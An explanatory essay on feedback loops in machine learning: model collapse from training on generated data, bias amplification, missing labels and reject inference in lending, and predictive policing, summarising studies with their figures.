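The researchers also proved a version of this for linear models. If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, the noise added in round i contributes in proportion to 1/i², so the total error stays below a fixed limit. In an experiment with images of faces, however, the error still rose slowly when old data were kept, and the later models stopped producing details such as glasses.

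The two results differ because they concern different errors. Hardt assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a model trained only on its own output doesn't change at all. Model collapse comes from the small errors that each round of training adds. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case: fit a bell curve to a sample, draw a new sample of the same size from the curve, fit another curve to that, and repeat. The mean drifts further from the original, while the spread shrinks towards zero.

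In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the first dataset defined what was correct, so keeping it in the training data kept later models close to the truth. An institution's oldest records may instead contain the error it wants to remove. Keeping those records still protects against new mistakes, but it slows the correction of old ones.

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who counted only error that grows without limit, thought the same graph showed that collapse could be avoided. Schaeffer, who also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, concludes with colleagues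 that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, especially that developers delete all earlier data. They take the loss of rare cases more seriously because it could particularly affect marginalised groups.

Results also differ on how much fresh data is enough. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that adding synthetic data generally does lasting damage unless its share shrinks to zero, but Hardt's formula allows full recovery even if that share stays at 90 per cent. One reason is that the generated data in Hardt's model improve every round, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* analyses the effect of mixing real data with synthetic data that differ from them.

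Errors from imperfect training can also accumulate. If each round adds an error of size η and a share s of the data is fresh, the long-run error is, by a rough calculation, at most η/s. That limit is ten times the single-round error when 10 per cent of the data is fresh, but only 1.1 times when 90 per cent is. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Their output gradually dispersed with 10 per cent fresh data and remained stable with 90 per cent. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that one of the approximations involved can alone cause drift, even with fresh data in every round. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also argues that developers need more human data than earlier work implied.

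According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier research shows that keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that the quality of the first model and the growth of the dataset also matter.

### When a loop amplifies a bias

A bias can grow when a system records only a model's most likely answer, as many do, rather than an average label or a faithful sample of the model's output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish the two. A classifier trained to minimise mistakes labels every woman a nurse. If it supplies four-fifths of the new labels and people supply the rest correctly, the share of nurses in the new labels rises from 67 to 93 per cent. A model that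 labelled a random two-thirds of the women as nurses would make more mistakes but preserve the proportion.

The same risk applies to an organisation that turns scores into yes-or-no decisions and trains on those decisions, and to engineers who train a language model on the majority vote of its own answers.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on this growth. Suppose people label m new examples each round and the model labels k, and a single round of training moves the bias by at most δ from that of its training data. If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the model's bias never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

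δ(m + k)/m.

The multiplier is one divided by the share of labels that come from humans, as in the rough calculation above. If one label in five comes from a human, the bias can grow to at most five times δ.

Their experiments show that the results depend heavily on δ. In one, half of the images were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model made 80 per cent of the new labels, the share of images it labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 points over the same rounds because there were more data, so a model can become more accurate and more biased at the same time.

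The second experiment used photographs of activities in which women were the majority, such as cooking. About 70 per cent of the human labels in these categories were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when models made 80 per cent of the labels, and 95 per cent when models made half. In activities where men were the majority, the models came to predict "male" more often. Because δ was so large, the theoretical limit was above 100 per cent and so did not constrain the bias.

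This limit is also measured against the human labels, so a loop that added no bias would still preserve any bias the human labelers started with.

In a third experiment, a language model completed sentences and then trained on its own completions. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model chose words partly at random, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely sentence, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theoretical limit. They then trained the model for five times as long so that it would copy its training data much more closely. This made the loop far more stable, and the final average fell to 0.8, but the model's perplexity, a measure of error on text it hadn't seen, rose from 32 to 599.

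## Credit: when rejected applicants leave no record

The theory of retraining usually assumes that every case gets a label, but lenders have only selective labels, because they see whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. The next model can learn from an approved applicant who defaulted, but not from a rejected applicant who would have repaid, since there is no repayment to record.

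Most applications in a lender's data can lack a repayment outcome. In the public files of the American online lender LendingClub, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans issued in 2012 with a known outcome, 8,644 of them defaults, and 337,277 rejected applications. The rejected applications, about 86 per cent of the combined total, have no repayment outcome. The recorded features of the two groups aren't quite comparable either, because the amount on an issued loan may be lower than the amount the borrower asked for.

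*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining on approved loans alone can end up arbitrarily far from the stable model that full labels would give, even if the model has no effect on anyone's behaviour. In the paper's example, a model scores each case as θx and accepts scores of zero or more. The training loss on accepted cases keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ to the highest value allowed.

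### A group that never gets a loan

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, study lending models that are retrained on the results of their own decisions. In each round, the lender fits a model to all its labelled cases, approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is above a threshold, such as 50 per cent, and collects their repayment records for the next round. Rejected applicants can apply again later, but their rejected applications add nothing to the training data.

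The system censors a type of applicant if, from some point on, every new model rejects them, so the lender never again observes whether anyone like them repays. Rejecting them may be the right decision, since the lender loses nothing if they would all have defaulted, but its records would look the same if they would all have repaid.

In one simulation, 15 per cent of applicants belonged to a group that was more likely than other applicants to repay. The starting data included members of the group who had defaulted but none who had repaid. The first model rejected the whole group, and so did every later one.

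The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.811 on the data the lender collected but 0.660 on an unbiased sample of applicants. A model that started with representative data scored 0.795 on the collected data and 0.756 on the unbiased sample. An engineer comparing the two models on the collected data would have chosen the worse one, because its mistakes about the group involved people whose repayment nobody observed.

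Other faults had the same effect. A lender might tighten its criteria for one round, perhaps during a recession, and the group would drop out of the data for good. Or the group's recorded features might change, for example if applicants no longer had to report owning a home.

Errors in the labels can also lead a model to reject everyone in a group, as in Blum and Stangl's example. Here, recording 40 per cent of the group's repayments as defaults was enough to cause this.

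| Fault at the start | AUC on collected data (with fault / without) | True AUC (with fault / without) |
|---|---|---|
| No repayers from the group | 0.811 / 0.795 | 0.660 / 0.756 |
| One round of stricter approval | 0.790 / 0.774 | 0.638 / 0.756 |
| Changed feature values for the group | 0.787 / 0.756 | 0.614 / 0.756 |
| Repayments recorded as defaults | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.738 / 0.826 |

In the first three rows the faulty system looks better than the sound one on the only data the lender has.

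### Recourse or random approvals

Chien and colleagues tested two ways of getting such a group back into the data. The first, called recourse, tells rejected applicants what they could change to get approved. The second approves 1 per cent of rejected applicants at random. They simulated 12 rounds of lending, with 100 new applicants per round, in eight settings.

In the setting closest to the one above, the features were real causes of repayment. With no safeguard, the group's approval rate was zero. Random approvals raised it to 14.6 per cent, or 21.3 per cent when they favoured the applicants with the lowest scores. Recourse raised it to 41.6 per cent, and recourse plus random approvals raised it to 53.0 per cent, close to the 58.6 per cent of a system with representative starting data. Changing the features through recourse also made applicants more likely to repay.

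The researchers conclude that recourse works best in such settings. It produced more approvals, but random approvals produced a slightly better model, with a true AUC of 0.738 against 0.727. The difference was larger when applicants could change their features without becoming more likely to repay. In that case, recourse raised the true AUC only from 0.697 to 0.707, while random approvals raised it to 0.763. The model learns little about a group from approving more of its members if they first had to change their applications to suit the model.

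The simulation also assumed that every rejected applicant followed the advice and applied again. Sometimes no change an applicant can make is large enough to win approval, and in one such test the group stayed shut out. Random approvals eventually reach every kind of applicant, but slowly. If a group makes up 1 per cent of rejections and the lender approves 1 per cent of rejections at random, only one rejection in 10,000 yields a label from that group.

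### When approved loans are a guide to rejected ones

A lender that doesn't want to make such loans can try to learn about rejected applicants from approved ones. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) give two conditions under which this works. Among applicants with the same recorded features, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay. Every type of applicant must also have some chance of approval. The repayment rate of approved applicants is then the right estimate for rejected applicants with the same features.

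A censored group fails the second condition, since it has no approved members to learn from. The first condition fails when staff act on relevant information that isn't in the data, as in the police searches. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, but a loan officer knows that 40 of them have a court judgment for debt. Twelve of those 40 would default, as would three of the other 60. If the officer rejects the 40, the default rate among approved applicants is 5 per cent, although the rate for all 100 would be 15 per cent. If the officer had instead rejected people for something unrelated to repayment, such as an accent, the default rate among approved applicants would also have been about 15 per cent.

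Coston and colleagues applied the idea to 7,414 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which the bank funded 44.9 per cent. Testing on funded applicants alone overstated the AUC of several models and, for every model, understated the gap in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. The researchers had to simulate the outcomes using a model of default among funded loans, so the experiment shows that testing on funded loans can mislead even when both conditions hold, but gives no evidence that they held at the bank.

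*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows analytically that naive solutions don't guarantee fairness over time. It proposes a method that corrects the measured fairness for likely errors in the predicted labels. The method performed about as well as a system with access to every true label, but that comparison was possible only because the environments were partly simulated, a limitation shared with the earlier work.

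### Reject inference

Lenders have long used **reject inference**, which means assigning labels to rejected applicants so they can be included in the training data. Experian's *A Unique Approach to Reject Inference Design* (2018) calls it standard practice. The crudest version labels every rejected applicant a defaulter. Another version scores them with a model trained on approved loans and labels everyone above a certain risk a defaulter. In parcelling, the lender groups rejected applicants by score and randomly labels a chosen share of each group as defaulters. This share can be higher than the default rate among approved applicants with similar scores.

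Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, developed a more cautious procedure, which they extended in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024). The later version works like this:

1. An algorithm compares each rejected applicant with the approved ones. The researchers drop those who are most different, because a model trained on approved loans can't judge them reliably, and those who are most similar, because they add little.
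2. A simple model, logistic regression, learns from the approved loans and scores a random sample of the remaining rejected applicants.
3. The applicants with the lowest predicted risk get the label "good", and a larger number with the highest predicted risk get the label "bad". Everyone in between stays unlabelled.
4. A stronger model, which combines many decision trees, learns from the approved loans plus the newly labelled cases.
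5. The process repeats until the stronger model stops improving on a test set that includes rejected applicants, or until no confident cases are left.

The labels in step 3 are pseudo-labels, so using one model for both jobs would mean training it on its own guesses. The weaker model is also better calibrated, meaning its probabilities are closer to actual default rates, and it gives extreme scores less often. It is less likely to fit quirks of the approved sample and, unlike a decision tree, can extend a trend beyond the range of the approved applicants. If nobody with an income below €1,000 got a loan, a tree treats an income of €300 much like the lowest income in its training data.

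Both papers appear to use the same 59,593 applications for small loans from a German online lender, called Kreditech in the first paper and Monedo in the second. The lender accepted 39,579 after scoring and rejected 18,047. It granted the other 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, and the researchers used these loans for the final test. The 2024 paper describes them as approved at random. The test therefore includes people the lender would normally have rejected, and few studies of reject inference have such data.

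In the test sample, 66 per cent of borrowers defaulted, compared with 39 per cent of those accepted after scoring. The lender historically accepted 20 to 40 per cent of applicants. If these rates were stable, by a rough calculation 16 to 27 per cent of the people it rejected would have repaid.

The 2024 paper reports these results on the test sample:

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate among those the model would accept |
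|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Label by own model with a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The self-learning procedure did best on every measure, but its advantage over ignoring rejected applicants was modest: it lowered the default rate by 1.8 percentage points. The earlier version gained only 0.6 points on a similar measure. Most of the other methods did no better on default rate than ignoring rejected applicants, and some did worse.

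The lender could not have found this out from its normal loans. In the 2019 study, models' AUC on accepted applicants was almost uncorrelated with their AUC on the test sample (correlation 0.01). Labelling every rejected applicant a defaulter did slightly better than ignoring rejected applicants when the researchers tested on accepted cases, but much worse on the test sample.

The 2024 paper also uses guessed labels for testing. The researchers took the old scorecard's default probability for each rejected applicant, drew a random label with that probability, and calculated the model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. They estimated that better testing was worth about $29 on a $375 loan when the lender used it to choose how many applicants to accept,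 while better training was worth about $3.

This is a surprisingly good result for labels that come from the lender's own scores, but it depends on those scores being roughly right about rejected applicants, as they apparently were here. For a group that the old scorecard wrongly rated as very likely to default, the random labels would be mostly defaults, and a new model that rejected the group would appear to do well.

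### When inferred labels repeat the lender's old view

In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues found that their procedure helped most when the lender accepted few applicants and when good and bad risks were easy to tell apart. On average it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost through the missing labels. The best results came from labelling only about 3 to 9 per cent of rejected applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data look like the applicant population, but the harm from wrong labels outweighed the benefit of better coverage. When staff overrode more than about 20 per cent of the model's decisions for unrecorded reasons, an older statistical correction, the Heckman model, worked better.

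None of this helps much with a censored group. Suppose a model gives members of the group a 30 per cent chance of repaying, based on a few early defaults. A cut-off at 50 per cent labels every rejected member a defaulter, so the next model learns from hundreds of labels that the group never repays. The self-learning procedure might avoid this by dropping the group in its first step as too unlike the approved applicants, but then the model learns nothing new about the group.

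SentiLink, an American fraud-prevention company, notes that the final model learns something from rejected applicants if the labelling model uses different features from the final model. A lender might have data that it can use to infer labels but not to decide on loans. FICO's *New technique for reject inference enables better, easier reconstruction* describes a method that infers the labels from the lender's past accept and reject decisions. This makes sense if the decisions reflected something staff knew about the applicants, but it also treats any prejudice in them as evidence that applicants would have defaulted.

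A model's agreement with past rejections doesn't confirm that they were correct. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, trained on approved applicants. The model classed 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and none as low risk, and the paper presents this as a sign that the rejections reflected "genuine credit risk indicators". The result shows that the rejected businesses had features associated with default among approved ones, but not that they would have defaulted, because nobody observed repayment outcomes for any of the 264.

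In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) found that accuracy slightly deteriorates when lenders repeatedly retrain models on the borrowers they approved. Their 2026 follow-up examines reject inference in such a cycle. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports that the follow-up found these methods can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of the cases a model is meant to find that it does find. If 90 of 100 applicants would default, a model that rejects everyone is 90 per cent accurate but identifies none of the 10 good borrowers.

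### Evidence from outside the lender

One way to correct for missing outcomes requires a "shadow variable", which helps predict repayment but has no influence on approval once the applicant's other features and true outcome are taken into account. Bücker looked for one in the files of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, of which 169 accepted applicants defaulted. Bücker had co-written an earlier study that applied such a correction to the same data, but this time found no usable shadow variable there or in a second, much larger dataset.

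Any competent lender will want to use characteristics that predict default to decide on loans. Once a characteristic influences approval, it can't serve as a shadow variable. A lender that chooses borrowers better is therefore less able to use its own files to correct for how it selected them.

One source of outside evidence is rejected applicants' borrowing from other lenders. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Gregory and Etimova, 2013) lists "bureau referencing" among the standard methods. *The Hidden Challenge of Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* explains that some modellers check credit bureau data to see whether a rejected applicant opened an account with another lender soon afterwards, and how they repaid it. FICO's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* reports a case study in which the company used bureau data to compare simulated approvals with the whole applicant population.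 Among approved applicants, default rates were significantly lower, and some of the usual relationships between features and default were flattened or even reversed. Reject inference done without seeing the real outcomes brought the estimates much closer to those outcomes. FICO sells credit scoring, and the approvals were simulated, so this is weaker evidence than the loans granted without scoring.

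The bureau scores that did poorly in the German lender's test are another company's predictions. Repayment of a loan from another lender is an actual outcome, but *The Hidden Challenge* warns that the other lender's credit limit and terms can produce very different payment behaviour. Someone who was refused a loan at 10 per cent interest and took one at 30 per cent may default because of the higher payments, and the first lender would then wrongly count the default as evidence that it was right to refuse.

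This evidence also exists only for people whom some other lender approved. Lenders that use similar data and models will tend to reject the same people. People without a credit history are the most likely to be missing from every lender's records. Chien and colleagues cite 2015 research that put their number at about 26 million in the United States. Some lender has to make them a first loan before anyone can see whether they repay. In experiments on three real datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2 to 5 per cent of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. However, approving none of them would have given the lender the highest accuracy.

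## Policing: when recorded crime follows the patrols

Past decisions shape police records, as they do lending records, but the gaps in police records are harder to see. Predictive policing systems use these records to forecast where crime will occur. Commanders send patrols to those places, and what officers find there goes into the data for the next forecast.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, drew attention to this loop with a study of Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

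They then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of such software. The algorithm comes from earthquake research. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly the same in both groups.

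That result involves no feedback, because the algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in the records. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes back into it. The forecasts then concentrated increasingly on the places the algorithm had already targeted. The 20 per cent was an assumption, and as The Markup (2021) points out, the study didn't use predictions from a working police system.

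Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because it could be compared with an independent survey. About 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use takes place indoors. The simulated loop doesn't depend on the survey, because even representative records would become unrepresentative as police found more crime in the places they targeted.

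### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a simple model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random. If it is red, the officer goes to A. If it is black, the officer goes to B.
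2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate in that area.
3. Put the ball back. If the officer found a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Ideally, each area would get patrols in proportion to its crime.

Suppose the crime rates are equal and the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The officer goes to A on about 60 per cent of days, so about 60 per cent of the new records come from A, and nothing pulls the split back towards 50:50. Chance can move the split a long way early on, but it settles as the urn fills. The final split is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting balls. A's final share averages 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the urn starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, the standard deviation is only about 1.5 points, so a police force with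 a long history of lopsided records would keep almost exactly the same imbalance.

Now suppose the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. The correct share of patrols for B is 11/21, or 52.4 per cent. If the officer divides the days evenly, B provides that same share of the finds. But when B gets 52.4 per cent of the patrols, it provides 54.8 per cent of the finds. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all patrols go to B.

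This shift can be very slow, though. If A and B start even, then by a rough calculation A's records would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B received 90 per cent of patrols. The shift is much faster if crime rates differ more, or if the system drops old records, which makes each new find count for more.

Ensign and colleagues ran the model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The area with the most drug records had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 new ones a day, and the second area had 379 and an estimated 2.82. Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate a system that uses only recent data. Based on the daily estimates, the top area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share converged to 100 per cent. The same thing happened when the researchers paired the top area with a randomly chosen one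 that had nearly two-thirds as much estimated drug use but only seven past incidents.

In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol's own algorithm, the split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not converge to the correct share. The finding of convergence to 100 per cent therefore applies to the urn model and not to the commercial software.

### Crimes that residents report

Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can call from either area wherever the officer is. In an extended version of the model, reports from both areas enter the urn every day, along with the crimes the officer finds in the area visited. If residents report crimes at the true rate, their reports move the split towards the correct one. When crime rates are equal and reports have some weight, the model settles at 50:50 whatever the starting records.

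When crime rates differ, including crimes reported by the public reduces the excess patrols in the higher-crime area but doesn't eliminate them. If the rates are 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B, and reported crimes and crimes found by officers have equal weight, the paper's formula sends 53.6 per cent of patrols to B, when the correct share is 52.4 per cent. For the two Oakland areas, it sends about 60 per cent to the one with more crime, instead of 56.7 per cent. The remaining error comes from the crimes officers find, which still over-represent the area with more patrols.

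Most police data comes from residents' reports. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80 per cent of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6 per cent from police at the scene. The loop in the urn model should therefore be weak for burglary, which victims report, and much stronger for drug possession, which officers usually find by looking for it.

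### Correcting for where officers went

If the officer spends 90 per cent of days in A, about 90 per cent of finds will come from A even when crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding 90 per cent of the finds from A and 10 per cent of those from B. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each find and recording the find only if the two balls differ in colour. The chance that a day produces a recorded find is then proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B, so the two areas contribute equally. This is a random version of inverse-probability weighting, which gives less weight to observations the system was more likely to collect.

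The correction changes only the software's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code. The correction applies to officers' finds and not to residents' reports, which don't depend on where the patrols went. In the simulations, the corrected urn converged to the right split, while PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it. But when patrols are split 90:10 between areas with equal crime rates, the method discards 82 per cent of finds.

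The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop twice as many people in A, and so find twice as much of the crime there, the corrected model would give A two-thirds of the patrols even if both areas had equal crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when finds and reports don't track true crime rates. The correction can't help an area that gets no patrols either, because there are no finds to reweight.

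*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) examined which conditions make such a loop worse. The researchers simulated 105 combinations of settings on synthetic crime data and measured how unevenly the model over-policed different districts. On average, their measure of unfairness rose from 0.7 to 21.5 per cent. The discovery rate for crimes outside predicted hot spots explained 69 per cent of the variation, and the rate inside them about 5 per cent. This difference may be partly due to the ranges tested, which were 20 to 50 per cent outside hot spots and only 80 to 100 per cent inside them. Still, the result suggests that sending some patrols outside the hot spots would help.

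### A simulation of Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, the older method it was meant to improve on. Hot-spot policing maps the density of past crimes and sends officers to the densest areas. The researchers tested two versions of it, one using a month of data and the other about a year.

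The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019 and used crimes from Baltimore's records. Each day the system placed 40 or 400 officers, depending on the setting. Each officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75 per cent chance. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40 per cent of crimes. Only detected or reported crimes entered the next day's data. The simulation included either all crimes or only aggravated assaults. The researchers ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times.

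They measured how unevenly police were distributed across neighbourhoods relative to crime, and the gap between mostly Black and mostly white neighbourhoods. The table gives the number of settings, out of eight, in which each problem grew over time:

| System | Unevenness across neighbourhoods | Racial gap in police relative to crime | Racial gap in share of police |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredPol | 8 | 6 | 4 |
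| Hot spots, one month of data | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hot spots, about a year of data | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Amplification was common under all three systems, so going back to the older maps would not remove the loop. On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in police share in five. But its distribution of police became more uneven in every setting, and the researchers warn that it could do worse than the older method over a longer period.

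Whether a racial gap grew depended on shifts in the crime data. In the settings where it shrank, the system had initially sent more police to one group of neighbourhoods and was moving towards the other. A rise in reported crime in a new place could cause such a shift. Semsar and colleagues expect the gap to widen again once the system passes equality, but 300 days were too few to confirm this. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones when it used data on all crimes.

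The researchers also describe a 2022 experiment by Chapman and colleagues that resembles the urn with equal crime rates. Given crimes scattered at random, PredPol's algorithm produced clear hot spots within 48 days, but none formed when the experimenters removed the feedback.

The Baltimore simulation treats the city's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, so it can't detect a bias that was already in those records. It also assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere and that patrols never prevent any.

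### The Los Angeles trial

Los Angeles police tested an algorithm between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in three divisions received a map marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm and a crime analyst each produced a map, and a random draw decided which one officers received. Officers didn't know which it was. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which are mostly crimes that victims report.

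Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Inside the boxes there were about twice as many arrests on algorithm days, but there was also more recorded crime:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst / algorithm | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst / algorithm |
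|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 / 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 / 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 / 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

This is evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests much more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. But there were so few arrests inside the boxes that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 70 per cent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76 per cent in the algorithm's. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders carried out the research. They acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to arrest, and that the comparison can't show whether arrests were biased under both methods.

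The trial also provides little evidence about feedback. Because the draw took place every day, the algorithm and the analysts worked from the same records, which included the results of both kinds of patrol. If earlier patrols had distorted those records, both maps could have reflected the distortion. Dividing arrests by recorded crime doesn't solve this, because recorded crime may itself be distorted.

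### When patrols prevent crime

The urn model assumes that officers find crime but don't deter it. If patrols prevent crimes that residents would otherwise have reported, more patrols lead to fewer recorded crimes. The next forecast then moves the police elsewhere, so the feedback loop limits itself instead of escalating.

Field trials give mixed evidence on how much crime such patrols prevent. In Los Angeles, with an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 per cent using the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent using the analysts' maps, but only the first drop was statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, describes the 7.4 per cent as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols, but Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better. *The effect of differential victim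 crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) summarises two other trials. The trial in Pittsburgh reported that serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in chronic ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, while the one in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction.

Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured how patrols affected crime records. In November 2019, a large American police agency added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its forecasts. Officers began receiving new boxes, the map areas they were told to patrol, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare the boxes officers received with similar boxes they never saw, adjusting for past crime in each place.

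Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30 per cent, with no sign that it had moved to neighbouring boxes. There was weak evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast. A system based on burglary and robbery would tend to send patrols away from places they had just covered, while one based on traffic offences would tend to send them back.

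Both effects may occur in the same system. Reports of gunfire roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, perhaps because residents were more likely to call when police were nearby or because officers heard the shots themselves. PredPol used these reports in its forecasts, but the fall in serious crime was about six times larger, so the overall effect on the forecasts was probably to move patrols elsewhere.

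Jabri also found racial differences that the Los Angeles study did not. Around the patrolled boxes, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. The two studies tested different things, since Jabri compared places with and without directed patrols, while the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol.

Jabri had no data on where officers went and didn't follow the effect through months of retraining. The 2025 and 2026 studies described above are simulations, and She and colleagues know of no real-world data that could validate their simulation. Some obvious places to collect such data have stopped using the technology. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles police ended their use of PredPol in spring 2020 and that Oakland's city council voted to ban predictive policing in January 2021.

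### Unequal reporting

A system that used only residents' reports would avoid the urn's feedback loop, but it could still send police to the wrong places. Akpinar and colleagues showed this with a simulation of Bogotá, based on a survey of about 10,000 residents. The share of victims who reported crimes to the police ranged from 13 per cent in one district to 33 per cent in others. If two areas had equal crime but reporting rates of 13 and 33 per cent, a model that allocated patrols in proportion to reports would send 72 per cent of the patrols to the area with the higher rate.

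The researchers simulated six years of crimes, removed a share in each district to match its rate of unreported crime, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose 50 hot spots of one square kilometre. In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victimisation and the lowest rate of reporting, it predicted 20 per cent of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported crimes, it predicted 126 per cent of the true number. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it.

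Patrols had no effect on the data in this simulation, so the error came entirely from the reports. In Hardt's terms, reports are a stable but wrong signal. Retraining on more reports would only make the model better at predicting who calls the police.

This may not always leave poor or minority areas with too few patrols. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which 44 per cent of assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender were reported, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial combinations. Local evidence is needed to establish the direction of the error.

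Even good survey data may not be enough to correct the predictions. The researchers divided each prediction by the true reporting rate for its district. This made the number of hot spots about right in most districts, but the model often still chose the wrong squares. A district's average rate doesn't show which of its squares had the most unreported crime. A full correction would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

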